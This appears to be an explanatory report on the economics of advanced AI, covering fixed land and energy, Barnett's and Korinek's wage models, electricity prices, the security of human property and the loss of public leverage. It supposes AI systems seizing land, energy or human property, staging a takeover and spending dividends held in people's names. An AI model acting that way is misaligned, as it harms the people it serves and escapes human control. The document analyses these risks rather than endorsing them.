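With c = 0.1 and λ = 1,000, wages halve while output and land rent rise about 500-fold. Wages would recover if technology doubled the productivity of everything, but land rent would rise to about 1,000 times its original level, because better technology also raises what an acre can earn.

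Suppose a tenant and a landowner each earn 100 a year and live off plots of land that rent for 20. Later their wages fall to 50 and the rent on each plot rises to 10,000. The tenant's whole wage now covers half a per cent of the rent. The owner can stay rent-free, or let half the plot and collect 5,000. Many real owners are somewhere in between, because a house on a small plot provides shelter but no food.

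How badly a tenant or a small owner fares depends on land's share of the cost of food. If that share is 30% and AI and capital grow a thousandfold, the model implies that food becomes four times as expensive relative to other goods. The wage then buys only an eighth as much food as before (1,000^(−0.3) = 0.126), and only better ways of producing food can make up for that. If AI and capital grew by 20% a year, they would reach a thousandfold increase in 38 years, and farm productivity would have to grow by 5.6% a year to offset the loss. US farm output grew by only about 1.5% a year between 1948 and 2021.

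Barnett's function also assumes that land's share of income stays the same. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) consider the case where land and the other inputs are complements. Land's share then rises, and in the long run the economy can grow only as fast as technology makes land more productive. If other inputs could easily replace land, its share would shrink and it would limit growth less and less.

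Korinek and Stiglitz point out that workers can lose even if production needs no land, because they still need somewhere to live. If landlords and investors get richer and buy the homes near the city centre, workers have to move further out and commute for longer.

They also suggest that a government could compensate workers by taxing land rent, which wouldn't harm production because the tax doesn't reduce the amount of land. In an example where workers originally receive 60 out of a total income of 100 and landowners receive 10, the thousandfold expansion leaves human workers with 30 and landowners with about 5,000. A 0.6% tax on rents would replace the lost wages, and a tax of a little over 4% would let workers buy as much food as before.

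### Barnett's forecast

Barnett expects technology to keep wages up for a while, possibly for many years after AGI arrives, because AI systems would do research as well as other work. But technology can't improve forever. Growth of 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, adding more AI and capital to the same land lowers wages.

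In an economy where only people work, wages cannot stay below the cost of living for long, because workers starve and the survivors, now scarcer, earn more. Thomas Malthus described this mechanism in 1798, and Barnett thinks it kept most people poor until the Industrial Revolution. With AGI, wages can fall to the running costs of AI systems, which can keep multiplying as long as wages cover those costs. If AI systems can do a person's work on less energy than it takes to feed that person, the wage will not buy enough food.

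In January 2025, Barnett guessed that there was a 1 in 3 chance that human wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. These odds don't come from the model, and they allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer to deal with people.

Barnett stresses that the forecast is about wages, not welfare. People could live comfortably on dividends, government support or charity, and Barnett is broadly optimistic that they will. But people who lost their property through expropriation or revolution might not be able to support themselves by working.

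### Two populations on the same land

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats people and machines as two populations that both supply labour and both absorb resources. People absorb food, and machines absorb electricity and materials. Each population grows when its members get more than they need for upkeep and replacement, and shrinks when they get less. In the simplest version,

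Y = T^α·(A_h·L_h + A_m·L_m)^(1−α)

where T is the fixed supply of land or energy, L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, and A_h and A_m measure how much work each one does. In the long run, all output goes to maintaining one population or the other. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), Korinek calls the possible combinations of the two the *absorption frontier*.

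Machines help people if an extra machine produces more than it absorbs. If s_h and s_m are the subsistence needs of a person and a machine, people who own all the land gain from having machines when

(1 − α)·A_m/s_m > A_h/s_h

The left side includes 1 − α because an extra worker on the same land adds less than the average worker produces.

Suppose α is 0.5, the land can support 100 people without machines, and a person does one unit of work per unit of resources absorbed. The table uses Korinek's formulas to show the largest number of people the land can support if people own all of it.

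| Work a machine does per unit of resources | People supported | Part of their living costs covered by wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100, with no machines | 50% |
| 4 | 133 | 25% |
| 10 | 278 | 10% |
| 100 | 2,525 | 1% |

Land rent covers the rest of people's living costs. In the top row, machines would use up more than they added, so each additional machine would reduce the number of people the land could support. Once a machine does more than two units of work per unit of resources, people are better off with machines than without them. In the bottom row, the land could support 25 times as many people, or a smaller number in great comfort. But if machines owned the land, those people would have to live on wages that covered at most 1% of their needs.

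Machines in the table earn only their upkeep. According to Korinek, one could equally well describe them as human property or as "emancipated but broke". They could become richer by saving more patiently than people, using their intelligence to get better terms, or taking resources, as computer viruses already do. Each gain would move the economy along the frontier towards more machines and fewer people. Korinek argues that people would not be necessary even as customers, because machines could produce everything for other machines.

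If machine productivity keeps growing, Korinek concludes that human wages and human numbers fall towards zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- People keep all the income from the fixed resources, so machines never own any.
- Machines have no use for any of the resources that go into what people consume.
- Machines need something that they can't get without human labour.

The assumption that populations grow until everyone lives at subsistence fits modern people badly, since birth rates have fallen as countries got richer. It probably fits machines better, because firms build more of them as long as they pay for themselves. The fall in wages follows from the growing number of machines, regardless of how many children people have.

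Korinek and Stiglitz describe how people might lose out to AI systems. At first, AI systems mostly need things that matter little to households, such as silicon, and people benefit from cheap goods. Computing power per dollar doubles roughly every two years, so computing becomes about 1,000 times cheaper in 20 years, while a person needs as much food as ever. As AI systems multiply, they start to bid for land and energy.

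The human population can shrink without anyone starving if many people decide they can't afford to raise enough children with the space, education and prospects they would want for them. For decades, this might look like an ordinary housing shortage with low birth rates.

### Could people trade only with one another?

The common reply that people could ignore the machines fails if they have to compete with them for land or energy. Without that competition, bakers, builders and doctors could go on trading with each other as they did before AI, so nobody would have to be worse off than before. Restrepo's zone without AGI is a formal version of this argument.

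To keep their current standard of living, people in a separate economy would need roughly as much land and energy as they use now. Farming alone takes up more than a third of the world's land. Modern hospitals and factories also have a minimum scale, so a few villages could not maintain that standard.

Tenants cannot keep their land if the owner decides to evict them. From the later eighteenth century, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted tenants because sheep farmers offered higher rents. The tenants knew how to feed themselves and could have kept trading with one another, but they needed their fields to do either.

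*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a global scenario in which farming becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. Food runs short, and people have too little economic or political power to stop it. Solar developers in the United States already often pay several times the usual rent for cropland, though solar panels cover only a tiny fraction of the country's cropland.

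The argument works better for landowners. If people together own enough land and energy, they can refuse every offer from AI systems and live as before, so any trade they accept should leave them better off as a group. But each owner decides alone. Korinek and Stiglitz expect owners to be tempted to sell, because people may be less patient than AI systems, and because AI systems may earn more from the land and so outbid other people. A farmer who sells gets rich, but the people who used to buy the farm's wheat have to find food elsewhere.

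Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest a human "reservation", a law that stops people from transferring some of their resources to AI systems. Because energy gets used up, the law would have to grant people a permanent right to a regular supply of it. A reservation would be expensive for owners, who in the earlier example would give up rents 500 times as high as today's. Alternatively, people could receive an income that rises with the prices of land and energy. This would let AI systems use the land, but people would depend on whoever paid the income. Both arrangements also rely on AI systems respecting the law.

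Even with enough land, a separate economy might lose its customers. If machine-made bread costs a tenth as much, each household saves money by buying it, and human bakers lose their income. The bakers can afford the cheap bread only if they own something valuable or find other work that pays enough. To protect them, the community would have to tax or ban machine-made goods, and everyone else would pay more for bread.

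The law would also have to let such a community remain self-sufficient. Colonial governments in Africa taxed huts and demanded payment in cash, which pushed self-sufficient farmers into wage labour. A yearly tax on the market value of land could have a similar effect. If land prices rose 500-fold, a family that only grew its own food could not pay the tax without selling land or renting it to AI firms.

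### Electricity bills as a small test

Data centres and households already compete for electricity. US household prices averaged 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour in July 2026, up 4.9% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). In 2025 they rose more than twice as fast as inflation, after roughly matching it from 2019 to 2024. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026) attributes the change to several causes, including growing demand, repairs to ageing grids, storms, wildfires and fuel prices.

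Data centres have clearly raised the wholesale prices that utilities pay for power. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, model the US markets hour by hour and estimate that by 2025 data centres had raised these prices by 6.9% nationally and 15% in northern Virginia. They expect the national effect to reach 12.3% by 2028. About half of the extra money generators receive is a transfer to plants that cost less to run than the market price and would have sold power anyway. Their owners gain from scarcity much as landowners do in Barnett's model.

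The pressure is greatest where supply can't expand quickly. The grid run by PJM, the largest US grid operator, was already congested when many of the data centres arrived. In the first seven months of 2026, wholesale power there cost $116.53 per megawatt-hour, 46% more than a year earlier (Utility Dive, 2026). Data centres, including ones that PJM only forecast, added $10.48 of that through the capacity market, which pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. This excludes their effect on energy and transmission prices. Over four capacity auctions, data centres accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46% of all charges.

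Electricity prices in North Dakota fell as large users arrived, because the state had plenty of gas, coal and cheap wind power, according to E&E News' *What AI data centers do — and don’t do — to electricity prices*.

Studies disagree about whether data centres raise household electricity prices. The MIT paper that EconoTimes describes covers 2010 to 2024 and finds that data centres raised household prices by 2.1%. Nordqvist's *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (2026) reports on a study by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, which estimates that data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised household prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour, about 4% of the total rise. A household that used 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $1.70 more on a bill of about $183. Rutgers' *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026) compares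 bills in 24 states up to 2024 and finds no reliable increase.

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, find that growth in data centres between 2019 and 2024 lowered household electricity prices by about 6%. Data centres may choose places with cheap power, which would distort a simple comparison. To avoid this, they use the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947. Firms later laid fibre-optic cable along these roads and built data centres near the cable, but the old plan should have little other effect on today's prices. They attribute the fall to more customers sharing the grid's large fixed costs. All three work for EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its funding from utilities.

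Watten and colleagues warn that their result could reverse if utilities can't add capacity cheaply enough. Their data and the Rutgers data both end in 2024, before the recent price jump in PJM. Wholesale costs also take time to reach household bills.

A utility's ownership may also matter. In the MIT study, the increase reached 5.6% at investor-owned utilities, while cooperatives, which their customers own, showed no increase. Cooperatives differ from other utilities in many other ways, so ownership may not be the reason. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports a study in which poorer rural households bore a disproportionate share of the costs.

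These effects are too small to threaten most households. Data centres used about 5% of US electricity in 2024, and a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecast quoted by EconoTimes puts their share at 11.8% in 2030. Firms can also build more power plants, while the supply of land is fixed. Household bills would be a stricter test of the fixed-factor argument if data centres used most of the electricity and suitable sites for power plants had run out.

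### Could technology or space lift the limit?

Better food technology would lower the cost of survival. A person needs roughly 100 watts of food energy on average. If a factory could make food from electricity and lost nine tenths of the energy in the process, feeding one person would take about 24 kilowatt-hours a day, or $4.40 at July's household price. People would then depend much less on farmland, but they would still have to compete with AI systems for energy. A tenfold rise in electricity prices would raise the cost to $44 a day. In a later talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek calls "post-scarcity" a misnomer because even cheap resources have prices, which someone with no income cannot pay.

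There is plenty of energy for now. Korinek and Stiglitz put human energy use at about 0.1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, but by the usual estimates it is closer to 0.01%. Starting from the lower figure, energy use would equal all of that sunlight in about 310 years if it grew 3% a year. At 20% a year it would take about 50 years, and solar panels would start to displace crops well before then.

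Energy and materials from space would raise the limit much further. They would help people most if they made Earth's farmland unattractive to AI systems, which would meet Korinek's condition that machines have no use for the resources people need. But nothing travels faster than light, so the reachable volume of space grows at most with the cube of time, which any steady percentage growth eventually overtakes. This limit might be many centuries away, but farmland could become expensive much sooner if launching equipment into space costs more than buying fields that are already flat, sunny and connected to a grid.

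## Whether property rights would hold

Suppose a retired teacher owns a field that an AI firm wants to cover with solar panels. She doesn't farm the field and couldn't defend it by force. She keeps it because a land registry lists her as the owner, a court will order trespassers off it, and police officers will carry out the order. Other people enforce property rights, and an owner who contributes no work, skill or force depends entirely on those people. In an AI-run economy, everyone who lived off dividends or rent would be in this position.

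### Who enforces ownership

AI systems would probably do most of the enforcing in such an economy:

- Registries and banks would keep the records of who owns what.
- Courts would settle disputes over those records.
- Police forces and armies would act against anyone who ignored the courts.
- Other owners would refuse to buy stolen property or to lend to a thief.

An AI system in one of these roles might protect a human owner because people had trained it to obey the law. It might also do so for selfish reasons, such as owning property that it fears losing, earning money by trading with people, or expecting to lose more in a fight than the field is worth. The debate about property is mostly about these selfish reasons, because they could protect people even if AI systems cared nothing for them.

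### Precedent and trade

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they need neighbours who respect their property, and the neighbours' other values matter much less. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably among vastly more capable robots if the robots dealt with people under the same laws they used with each other, but he doesn't explain in the post why they would.

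Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that even if human work had become worthless, AI systems with property of their own would have the same reason not to rob people that the other 49 states have not to rob Alaska. Alaska has about $1 trillion of wealth, not counting federal property, and the other states could take it by changing the constitution or winning a civil war. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because, if they took it, everyone would wonder who was next, and people would stop working and investing.

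Alaska is a favourable example, though, because Alaskans vote, have relatives in other states and resemble other American owners. If Alaskans lost their property, Texans might well fear being next, but an AI system need not see the same loss by human owners as a precedent for itself.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, rely on trade instead. In their model, a side that attacks an unprepared opponent gains 5,000 and the opponent gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if they ignore each other, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. If AI systems can own property and make enforceable contracts, the two sides can also make small trades, each worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than it would have from a successful attack. Even then, both sides might attack, because a side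 that expects an attack does best by attacking too.

The count of 1,667 treats a gain years from now as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just mean more trades. That is true only up to a point. If δ is the value of a gain at the next trade relative to the same gain now, endless trade is worth

3 / (1 − δ)

This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, each side would have to value a gain a year from now at at least about 80% of the same gain today. If either side is less patient than that, no number of trades makes peace the better choice.

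People also need something to trade. They can sell their land and other resources, but Salib and Goldstein concede that once these are sold, peace depends on the value of human labour. Renting out the land would not solve this problem, because a tenant strong enough to seize the land could use it without paying.

They think human labour could stay valuable for a long time if AI systems were short of something that people don't use, such as chips. An AI system might then benefit from hiring people to maintain its servers and paying them in energy. If energy were scarce, the AI systems would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". This is close to Korinek's condition that machines have no use for the resources people need.

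Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in these studies could offer each other goods and work, and people who only own things might not be able to.

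### A rule that leaves people out

AI systems could respect each other's property without respecting anyone else's. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that nobody considers a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen. AI systems might also be able to reach agreements by inspecting each other's minds for honesty, or by jointly building a new AI that they all trusted. People couldn't join such agreements, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a trick. The supplement describes a hypothetical city whose laws give most of the property to mice, and predicts that people would soon hold nearly all the power there.

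Assadi considers three rules that could replace today's property law. Property might belong only to a single dominant AI, only to agents with superhuman skill at coordination, or only to AI systems in general. A single dominant AI would have no other agents to reassure. Assadi thinks it would most likely arise if AI improved its own software explosively, and puts the chance of that at 5% to 10%. Superhuman skill at coordination would not remove the two main obstacles to bargains between rational parties, which are that the parties hide information from each other and can't bind their future selves. Neural networks are opaque even to the AI systems that run on them, so sharing the networks would not fully solve either problem.

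Assadi also doubts that humans and AI systems would form opposing sides, since mixed coalitions seem just as likely. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't rob him. That comparison leaves out the police, whom neither of them controls, and the ice-cream seller would be less safe if Amazon also ran the courts.

The less people own, the less AI systems would gain by seizing it. If people own 1% of everything, taking all of it makes the AI systems about 1% richer, and a slight loss of confidence in property rights would cancel the gain. If people own half, taking it doubles the AI systems' wealth. So a shrinking share might make human owners safer from a united AI coalition. It would do less to protect them from a single AI firm that wants one field, because the firm would get the whole field while everyone shared the damage to confidence.

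Another calculation concerns the cost of fighting. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40% from fighting. Peace is possible if both sides get at least that much. More generally, if the AI systems win with probability *p* and the war destroys a fraction *d* of everything, the most that people can keep without making war the better choice for the AI systems is

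1 − p(1 − d)

| AI systems' chance of winning | Resources the war destroys | Largest share people could keep |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 99% | 20% | 21% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% |

If people owned half of everything in the last row, their property would be in danger because they would own far more than they could defend. They might give up most of it peacefully and still be rich, since 2% of an economy 1,000 times the size of today's would be 20 times today's whole economy. But the AI systems might demand more as they grew stronger, and they could break any earlier promise not to.

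The middle row shows how much the weaker side gains from being able to cause damage. Trammell and Patel suggest that people no longer needed for production might keep real power if they could still destroy enough. Salib and Goldstein mention a system that would automatically destroy valuable resources after an AI takeover. But such a system could go off by mistake or let a few people blackmail everyone else.

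### Thompson's objection

Trammell and Patel forecast that the heirs of today's rich will end up with nearly everything. In *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery, Ben Thompson doubts that property law would last long enough for this to happen. He finds it odd to imagine that humans would still control AI with such fantastic abilities, and that the property laws of 2025 would still govern it. He thinks it is more realistic that humans would lose control of AI. If people did stay in charge and machines could make almost everything, he would expect ideas about property to change considerably.

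The objection is a good reason to doubt any forecast about inheritances a century from now, but Trammell and Patel's forecast is conditional. They think AI might make the world more stable, so that wars and revolutions no longer break up old fortunes, and they warn that a ruling elite with an obedient robot army could suppress revolts more easily. Property might then become more secure for whoever commanded the robots. Other owners could not count on either outcome to protect them, because people without power have little influence over new property laws.

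### What history suggests

Some seizures did the damage that Assadi predicts. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned crops from peasants. By 1921 large-scale industry produced about a fifth of its 1913 output, though the civil war caused much of the fall. In 1972 Idi Amin expelled Uganda's Asian minority, and the government gave thousands of their firms and farms to new owners. Many soon failed because the new owners lacked the skills and contacts to run them.

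In both cases the victims were people whose work the economy needed. Japan's landlords are closer to the retired teacher, since many of them only collected rent. During the American occupation after the Second World War, the government bought their land at fixed prices and sold it to the tenants who farmed it. Inflation made the payments to the landlords almost worthless. Harvests grew afterward, and Japan later had one of the fastest economic booms in history. Investors seem to have understood that the government was taking farmland and not factories.

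| Owners | What they lost | What they kept or received |
|---|---|---|
| Irish landlords, from 1903 | Most of their farmland | An agreed price plus a 12% bonus from the British government |
| German royal families, 1918–26 | Their thrones | Large estates and, for the former emperor's family, 15 million marks |
| Japanese landlords, 1946–50 | Most rented land, whose share of farmland fell from 46% to about 10% | Payments that inflation nearly wiped out |
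| East German estate owners, 1945 | All estates of more than 100 hectares | Nothing |
| Native American tribes, 1887–1934 | 90 million of their 138 million acres | The remaining land, much of it poor |
| Indian princes, 1971 | Yearly payments that the constitution had guaranteed | Much of their private property |

Several of these owners kept their wealth for a time after losing office. In 1926, 14.5 million Germans voted to take the royal families' property without compensation, but the proposal needed about 20 million votes to pass. The same families lost their eastern estates in 1945 under Soviet occupation authorities and local communists. India's princes gave up their states in return for the guaranteed yearly payments, which lasted about two decades. The government could end the payments without seizing anything. Irish landlords did much better because they had strong allies in the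 British Parliament.

Seizures from minorities show that a government can rob one group while protecting other people's property. In 1938 the German government ordered Jews to register all assets above 5,000 Reichsmarks, which made the assets easier to seize. In the same decade it sold its shares in large banks to private investors, who evidently trusted it with their money. Assadi quotes the pastor Martin Niemöller's warning that persecution spreads from one group to the next, and it did spread, but most German businesses kept their property.

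In the United States, the Cherokees had treaties, a written constitution and, from 1832, a favourable Supreme Court ruling. Their land was good, and prospectors had found gold on it. The army forced them out in 1838, and thousands died. Assadi blames the removal on racist ideology and too few police to keep settlers off the land, and argues that it hurt Americans badly because other tribes stopped trusting their offers. But the country grew rapidly in the following decades, and settlers' titles stayed reasonably secure.

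Assadi's clearest example of a seizure that benefited those who carried it out is Tasmania, where Europeans killed or removed nearly all of the people in the nineteenth century. The Tasmanians had no authorities the newcomers could negotiate with. Assadi concludes that human owners would be in most danger if a separate and far stronger society of AI systems appeared suddenly, and would be safer if human and AI organisations mixed slowly.

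Seizures can also continue long after they start to damage trade. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized its victims' assets and used them to find more victims. Creditors could not recover loans to an imprisoned merchant, so foreigners became reluctant to do business in Portugal. The Inquisition nevertheless operated from 1536 to 1821. The merchants who bore most of the cost did not control the Inquisition.

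Fear of setting a bad precedent has sometimes protected even an enemy's property. In December 2025, European Union leaders decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead of using the Russian central bank's frozen assets. Belgium, where most of the assets were, feared lawsuits and retaliation, and the European Central Bank had warned about trust in the euro. During the First World War, by contrast, the US government seized the American business of the German drug company Bayer and auctioned it for $5.3 million. Germany was already at war with the United States and could do little more to retaliate.

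Owners in these cases usually kept something if the people who enforced the law still needed them, feared them or belonged to their class. They lost the most when they were easy to tell apart from other owners and held land, which they couldn't take with them. Human owners in an AI economy would also be easy to tell apart. Shares might be somewhat safer than land if people and AI systems owned the same companies, since wrecking a company would hurt both. But whoever controlled the share register could delete the human names.

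### Does the state matter more when people stop earning wages?

Kulveit, replying to Tom Davidson's criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that property is less stable than people in Britain and the United States think, because it depends on a state to enforce it. He adds that people living off investments or public benefits would depend on the state more than they do now. Davidson asks why, since property already depends on the state completely. He agrees that people who needed tax-funded income would rely on the state more, but expects many to own capital and not need that income.

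David Duvenaud answers that wages limit the damage from a single theft. A worker who loses all their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Suppose one person earns 38 a year from work and 2 from investments, while another gets all 40 from investments. A government that seized all investments would cut the first person's income by 5% and the second's by 100%.

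Davidson discusses how often enforcement might fail, while Duvenaud discusses the consequences. Even rare failures would be serious for people without wages. If the chance of losing everything were 0.5% a year, about 22% of people would lose everything within fifty years, and 39% within a century. Spreading investments over several countries would help only if those countries didn't change their laws at the same time. Workers have some protection of their own, because an employer who stops paying them loses their work.

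Kulveit adds that people could keep their property and still lose the use of it. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and its predecessors collected money that the king could spend. The present king has almost no say in how the revenue is spent. AI systems might similarly collect dividends in people's names but decide how to use the money themselves.

### Can an AI system own property?

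Under current US law, AI systems are not legal persons, so they can't own property or make contracts in their own right. Since 2022, legislators in 12 states have introduced bills to make this explicit, and such bills have become law in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Tennessee's bill passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2 (AI Law Wiki, *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*, 2026). A similar bill passed the Oklahoma House 94 to 2 in March (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026).

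The first laws mentioned AI almost in passing, and Idaho's also covers animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Newer bills are more specific. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from legal personhood, and the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would exclude them from the definition of a person. AI Frontiers reports that the bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would also bar AI systems from activities such as owning property and holding corporate office. State laws could still conflict with federal policy. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 calling for an end to separate state regulation of AI.

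The four laws change little for now, because AI systems had no such rights before. They mainly stop judges from granting those rights. They also don't settle whether AI systems can run a company that is a legal person. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, but a human director could approve whatever an AI system recommended. In 2021 Wyoming began to let certain companies register as "algorithmically managed", meaning that software makes the decisions. So capital could become AI-owned, in the sense that AI systems control its returns, even in a state where they can't legally own anything.

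One argument against AI personhood is that new legal persons would be cheap to create. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analyses personhood as a form of limited liability, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). An owner could split a business among many AI entities that each hold almost no money, so a victim who sued one would collect very little. A flaw in a model they share could also make them all cause harm at once. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that personhood for advanced AI systems would be disastrous and that natural persons should stay in control.

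Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems property and contract rights but no right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their workings private. AI Frontiers acknowledges that a powerful AI might use legal rights to build up wealth at everyone else's expense. But if AI systems own nothing, they lose the main reason Assadi gives for respecting human property.

Governments might also be tempted to seize AI property. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality among a country's residents is the same whether income goes to foreign owners or to autonomous AI. Many oil-producing countries nationalised foreign companies' oilfields in the 1970s, and voters might see an AI system's power stations in much the same way. If Assadi is right about precedent, such a seizure would give AI systems less reason to respect what people own.

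## States and publics when human work is no longer needed

Owners who do no work depend on the state to protect their property, and people who own nothing would depend on it for their income. How much either group could rely on the state depends on why governments serve their citizens.

### Why governments serve their citizens

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people influence institutions deliberately when they vote, protest or choose what to buy, and also without trying, because institutions can't run without them. Even a dictator needs workers to tax, officials to carry out orders and soldiers to fight, and so has some reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI did all this work, that reason would disappear, and governments could drift away from what people want without anyone planning it.

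Suppose a selfish government spends $100,000 on a child's schooling and health, which raises the child's lifetime earnings by $500,000. With a 30% tax on earnings, the government collects $150,000 and makes a profit of $50,000. If competition from machines cuts the extra earnings to $100,000, the government collects $30,000 and loses $70,000. It might still spend the money if it cared about the child or feared the parents' votes.

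States' need for soldiers has given people leverage too. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after millions had fought in the First World War. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men too young to vote. In the interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud argues that democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them power had stronger armies and economies.

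Being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment, though. American planters depended completely on the people they enslaved. Governments also look after many people whose work they don't need. About a third of US federal spending goes on Social Security and Medicare, which mostly support the retired. But pensioners vote, and most workers support pensions because they expect to need one someday. A fully automated economy would have no workers, so people would have only their votes to protect them.

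Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that paying taxes gives people much of their influence. He thinks more of it comes from what they can do if a government mistreats them, such as strike, rebel or not be there to do the work.

The threat of revolt can be put into a simple formula. A ruler who would lose everything in a revolution, and who cares only about the average outcome, will pay for peace up to

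chance of a successful revolution × ruler's income

A ruler with an income of 1,000 and a 10% chance of losing it to revolution would pay the public up to 100 to remove that risk. If automated police cut the chance to 0.1%, the most the ruler would pay falls to 1. But if the ruler's income also grows a hundredfold, it rises back to 100, so people could lose 99% of their leverage and still receive as much as before. The ruler could also spend the money on more police. If robots could remove the remaining risk for 5, the ruler would have no reason to pay the public 100.

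### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues expect people's losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state to reinforce each other. A company that replaces its staff with AI has more money to lobby for laws that favour automation and to pay for media that make automation look natural or even admirable. Voters might try to protect human jobs by law, but they would face opposition from companies that profit from automation and from a government that depends on taxes from those companies.

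Culture matters here partly because customs that stopped people from working or raising children used to make a society poor and weak, and so tended to die out. Once machines do the work, a culture can be terrible for people without making the economy any less productive.

Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how strong this feedback is, but a simple calculation shows why its strength matters. Suppose that losing 1% of their economic influence costs people *a*% of their political influence, and that losing 1% of their political influence costs them another *b*% of their economic influence. An initial economic loss of *x*% then grows to

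x + abx + (ab)²x + … = x / (1 − ab)

as long as *ab* is less than one. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, a 10% loss grows to about 13%. If both are 0.9, it grows to about 53%. If *ab* is one or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left or something outside the loop stops them.

The same feedback would also amplify gains. When one of the paper's authors argued that the loop could easily work against people, Tom Davidson asked why the three areas wouldn't keep each other healthy, given that they start out fairly healthy. Feedback magnifies whatever push comes first, so it doesn't determine the direction by itself. Automation pushes against people, but a large enough public stake in AI profits could push the other way.

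### The evidence from oil

Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government depends largely on *rents*, such as the profit from selling oil for far more than it costs to pump.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income, religion and earlier type of government. Ross suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces. An oil economy may also produce fewer of the educated, specialised workers who tend to demand a say in government. In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), he found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last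 longer.

Comparisons between countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in much more than oil. Bad government may also cause dependence on oil, by making a country's other industries fail. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, therefore compares each country with itself over time, using data that go back to 1800. Its statistical models include *country fixed effects*, which remove permanent differences between countries. If oil weakens democracy, a country should become less democratic, or democratise less, as its dependence on oil grows. Haber and Menaldo found no such pattern, and some of their results suggested that resources help democracy.

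Andersen and Ross re-examined the same data and models in *The Big Oil Change*. They concede that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but find a pronounced curse from about 1980. They explain this by arguing that foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments took over the oilfields or demanded a much larger cut. Rulers could then live off the money themselves.

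If that is right, it matters who receives the profits from AI, which now go to private companies. A government that has to tax those companies is in a weaker position than a king who owns the oil, and it may still need public support to make them pay. It would be much more like an oil state after 1980 if it owned the AI systems or had merged with the companies that did.

Norway and Botswana show that resource wealth doesn't have to ruin a country. *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011) names both as successes. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969. It taxes oil profits at 78% and has saved much of the money in a public fund, worth about $2 trillion in late 2025, or some $350,000 per resident. Botswana found diamonds in 1967, soon after its first elections, and in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since independence.

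Living standards vary widely among autocratic oil states. Qatar's citizens have little political power but live very well, while foreigners with few rights do most of the work. Equatorial Guinea became one of the richest countries in Africa per person, but a 2006 survey found that about three quarters of its people lived in poverty. People who lose political influence can live well or badly, depending on what the ruler decides to give them.

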